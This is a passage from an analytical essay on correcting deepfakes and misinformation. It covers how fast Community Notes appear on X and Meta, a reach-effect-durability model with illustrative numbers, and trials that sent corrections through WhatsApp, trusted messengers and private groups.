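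The AI writers also have to wait for users to flag a post. In the largest and fastest of the lists they work from, the median post was already about three hours old. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that successful notes from its own AI writer took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. The difference just missed statistical significance.

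Replies from ordinary users appear much faster than notes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took about a day. But a reply sits below the post among many others, and most viewers probably never read it.

*Fact-check? True!* (2026) explains that X doesn't allow notes classifying a post as "not misleading" to reach helpful status, so they never appear beneath the post. If a politician falsely calls a real recording a deepfake, a contributor therefore has to put the note on the politician's denial, where people who see only the recording will miss it.

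### What a note does to a fake that is still spreading

Slaughter and colleagues estimated the effect of notes by tracking 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared.

After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the activity came before the note. The effect on reposts depended heavily on how quickly the note appeared.

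| When the note appeared | Reduction in the post's total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours after the post | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% |
| After 47 hours | 0.1% |

Other differences between the posts may explain part of this pattern. In the group whose notes came latest, views grew 13.6% more than expected after the note, so late notes may have drawn attention to posts people had stopped looking at. Notes seemed to reduce reposts more when a post included an image or video, and when the note writer flagged altered media, which is encouraging for correcting deepfakes.

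By these figures, roughly 37% of the average noted post's views came while the note was showing. Without a note, the post would have had about 2.89 million views. The note prevented about 160,000 of them, or 13.5% of the views the post would have gained after the note appeared. The post would therefore have gained about 1.18 million views in that period (160,000 / 0.135), but it gained about 1.02 million, out of a total of 2.73 million.

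Multiplying that 37% by the share of misleading posts that get a note gives an estimate of the share of views that come with a correction. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception for the news site Indicator, measured how often notes appeared on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), he reports that X showed a note on 20.5% of the debunked posts on its platform, and Instagram on 3.0%.

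| Posts | Share that show a note | Estimated share of views with a note |
|---|---|---|
| X posts with a proposed note, 2021 to January 2025 | 13.55% | 5% |
| X posts with AI-generated video and a proposed note, to January 2026 | At most 36% | At most 13% |
| X posts that AFP debunked | 20.5% | 8% |
| Instagram posts that AFP debunked | 3.0% | 1% |

The estimates are crude. The 37% comes from X in 2023, and notes may now appear at a different speed, particularly on Instagram. Posts that show notes tend to spread more widely than those that don't, so the true share of views could be higher than in the table, but people can scroll past a note without reading it. The table also counts views rather than people, and it includes only corrections that appear as notes, while some viewers will hear about a fake from the news or a friend. Even so, about 10% seems a reasonable working figure for the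 reach of a correction that depends on a platform to deliver it.

### After Meta dropped its US fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Stephan Mündges reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) that the programme published about 50,000 notes in its first year and a half, and that more than 200 million people in the US saw at least one in July 2026. By comparison, Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025.

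That comparison may make the notes look worse than they are. The EU is a bigger market, and its figure includes every copy of a post that Meta's systems matched to a fact-check. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the US as it did under the fact-checking programme. There doesn't seem to be a public count for the old US programme to check this against.

Copies matter for deepfakes because people download and repost videos. According to Mündges, each copy of a post on Meta's platforms needs its own note, which volunteers have to write and rate from scratch. Under Meta's fact-checking programme, automated systems could label a copy immediately. X now automatically attaches notes to other posts containing the same image. A "false" rating from Meta's fact-checkers also reduced how widely a post spread, which Meta's notes don't do. People in other countries don't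 see notes by US users.

Volunteers in the US programme can write notes on false posts by politicians, which Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers from flagging. In the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned US politics and some corrected politicians, though many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

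Campaigns now make deepfakes themselves. The American Prospect (2026) describes a video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reads out his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appear in tiny letters in one corner. Because the posts are real, a correction would have to explain that he never recorded the video without implying that the posts are fake too.

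Meta's *Community Notes PAO* describes notes as adding context to "public, organic content", which leaves out private messages and paid advertisements. Fake advertisements like the ones that used the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar would have to be dealt with another way.

Meta has asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, how to expand notes to other countries. The Board wrote in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that delays and the small number of published notes raise "serious doubts" about whether notes can deal with harmful misinformation. It added that X's algorithm represents disagreement along a single scale, and that Meta had given no sign that its own would differ. In a country where people divide by religion, language and caste, a note could win support from both ends of that scale and still reflect only the majority's view. This failure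 would be most dangerous for a fake about a religious minority.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Oversight Board then asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with the notes (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Fact-checking continues there for now, and Meta doesn't show the notes to the public during the test.

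### How much false belief a correction undoes

Reach matters because it multiplies everything else:

share of false belief undone = reach × effect × durability

Effect is the share of false belief that the correction removes among people who see it, or 1 − R, where R is residual influence. Durability is the share of that improvement that lasts as long as it matters, for example until an election.

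Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that a million people watch a deepfake and 300,000 of them believe it. A neutral fact-check reaches 10% of viewers and halves false belief among them, and 80% of that reduction lasts. A correction from an in-group messenger reaches 30% of viewers and cuts false belief among them by 55%, and again 80% of the reduction lasts. The two middle rows of the table change reach and the size of the reduction one at a time.

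| Correction | Reach | Effect | Durability | Share undone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact-check | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.0% | 12,000 |
| In-group messenger with the fact-check's reach | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 4.4% | 13,200 |
| Fact-check with the messenger's reach | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 12.0% | 36,000 |
| In-group messenger | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 13.2% | 39,600 |

The in-group messenger corrects 27,600 more people than the fact-check. Wider reach alone would account for 24,000 of them and better persuasion alone for 1,200, and the remaining 2,400 come from the combination of the two. Because most of the gain comes from reach, a neutral fact-check that the messenger passed on would do nearly as well.

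The small difference in effect fits the experiments, in which who delivered the correction usually mattered little. The difference in reach is more of a guess, because no study has measured what share of a deepfake's viewers a party figure or preacher can reach. A preacher may reach nearly all of a congregation of 500, but that is a tiny part of an audience of a million. A national politician can reach far more people, though perhaps not the ones who saw the fake.

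The formula assumes the correction reaches believers as often as other viewers, which probably overstates the effect of fact-checks. If the fact-check reaches 12% of the 700,000 viewers who doubted the video but only 5% of the 300,000 who believed it, its overall reach is still about 10%, but it now undoes only 2% of the false belief, or 6,000 people. A campaign that counts views of its correction can therefore easily overestimate its effect.

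Corrections from in-group messengers can also miss the people who believe the fake, because a politician's colleagues mostly reach supporters, who already tend to doubt a damaging fake. A messenger who reaches believers may therefore be more useful than one with a larger audience, even if both say the same thing.

### Repair and prevention

A correction that appears on a fake video early can repair false beliefs, prevent new ones by warning everyone who watches later, and slow the video's spread. If it comes after most people have watched, it can only repair beliefs.

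Suppose a platform labels the same deepfake after 800,000 of its million viewers have seen it. Assume that every later viewer notices the label and that it has the same effect and durability as the fact-check (0.50 and 0.80). Of the 200,000 later viewers, 60,000 would have believed the fake, and the label prevents 24,000 of them from doing so. The neutral fact-check still reaches a tenth of the earlier viewers and corrects 9,600 people. Together, the label and the fact-check prevent or correct belief in 33,600 people, or 11.2% of those who would otherwise have believed the fake. If the label had appeared after 500,000 views, the total would have been 66,000, or 22%.

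In this example, the early label achieves more than the in-group messenger in the previous table. But platforms label only a small share of fakes, and a campaign can't choose which ones. A messenger who already knows whom to call for evidence could at least issue a correction on the first day.

Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median institutional fact-check came four days after a false narrative first appeared. At that speed, a deepfake released on the weekend before a vote would usually not be fact-checked until after the polls had closed.

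Delaying a correction seems to matter mainly because fewer people see it. A late correction can still work on those who do. In the warehouse fire experiment, a later correction worked about as well as an immediate one, but the delay was only a few minutes, and a week might matter more.

### Sending corrections through trusted channels

Several projects have tried to increase reach by sending corrections to people through a source they already follow. None of the projects tested deepfakes.

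For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with a civil society organisation in Zimbabwe that sent a WhatsApp newsletter to about 27,000 subscribers. They randomised when subscribers received messages correcting false claims about Covid-19. In a survey of 864 people, those who had already received the messages scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the virus. The researchers also estimated that the messages reduced the share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points. They measured this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which ones. This makes it easier to be honest, but the estimates are usually imprecise, so the 30 points may be too high.

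The subscribers had chosen to receive the newsletter, so the researchers already had a way to reach them. The survey covered only about 3% of them, and those who answered were probably more attentive than the rest. No group received the same messages from an unfamiliar organisation, so the trial shows that corrections can work through a trusted channel but not how much the trust added to their effect.

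Keeping people's attention for longer is harder. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) sent South Africans fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, as text messages or podcasts. To encourage people to keep up with the fact-checks, they offered small rewards for answering quizzes on them. Participants took in much of the content and became better at recognising new falsehoods about politics and health, especially when they received short texts.

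A fact-checker without money for rewards would probably hold fewer people's attention, so the results are better evidence of what regular fact-checks can do than of how many people would read them. The preference for short texts is still useful, since an unpaid reader needs only a few seconds to read a short message. Even a channel that people trust can lose most of its audience, as the Indian phone campaign by Armand and colleagues did.

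The American writers' organisation PEN America tried personal conversations instead. Over nine months, it trained 501 "trusted messengers" in 23 workshops, mainly in Phoenix, Miami and Dallas, according to its *Exploring How to Build Community-Level Resilience Against Disinformation*. It asked them to persuade at least one friend or relative to add a new source to the news they followed. PEN America's partners included a Baptist church, libraries, a teachers' union and branches of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

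On a scale from 1 to 10, the messengers' average confidence about having difficult conversations rose from 6.31 before the workshop to 8.18 afterwards, but had fallen to 7.26 within the following two weeks. Only 165 people filled in the first survey and 150 the second. PEN America mostly measured the messengers and not the people they spoke to, so nobody knows whether anyone changed their news habits or stopped believing something false. The messengers weren't correcting a particular claim.

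PEN America estimates that the project prompted about 1,300 conversations, between two and three per messenger. If each had been with a different viewer of the deepfake in the example above, they would have reached 0.13% of its viewers. Conversations like these might still be worth having, for example to prepare people for the next fake, but they can't spread as fast or as far as a viral video unless the people who hear the correction pass it on.

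### Closed messaging groups

Only members of a private WhatsApp group can correct a fake posted there, and researchers outside the group can't count how many people saw the fake or the correction.

*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020) provides the most direct evidence, from surveys, experiments and interviews in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The average user shared content in small private groups that left no trace online. People reported seeing false claims on messaging apps more often than true ones from mainstream media. In India, for example, they reported seeing 37% of the false claims and 29% of the true ones. These memories are unreliable, because people said they had seen claims the researchers had invented about as often as false claims that had actually circulated.

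The researchers also found that people were more likely to share a correction from a close friend or family member than from an acquaintance, and from someone who thought like them than from someone who didn't. The messenger's identity can therefore increase a correction's reach even if it doesn't make the correction more effective. In the earlier example, a correction that people forward would reach more of the fake's viewers without extra work by the first messenger. Voice messages also got more attention than text or images, though the researchers couldn't compare formats in Nigeria.

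Getting someone to start is the difficulty. Participants described correcting others as highly stressful and unusual, and the researchers concluded that only very motivated people do it. Group size should matter too. If each member independently has a 2% chance of posting a correction (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

where n is the number of members who could speak up. That gives about 64% for a group of 50 but only 18% for a group of 10. So a fake might go unchallenged in most small family chats even if larger groups usually caught it. Real members don't act independently, however. People may stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak, or join in once one person has.

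The Indian experiments on peer corrections suggest that a brief objection can be enough, but a group member must first know or suspect that the video is fake. Factchequeado, a fact-checking network for Latino audiences in the US, runs a WhatsApp chatbot to which people can send doubtful posts for its staff to check, according to The American Prospect. A member could then take the answer back to the group. Because someone has to doubt a post before sending it, a convincing deepfake is less likely to reach the service than a clumsy one.

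Members of private groups also tend to agree with each other. The researchers in India, Nigeria and Pakistan point out that people who volunteer corrections mostly see messages that fit their own views. A deepfake that supports a group's opinions would therefore spread among people who trust one another, and few of them would want to question it.
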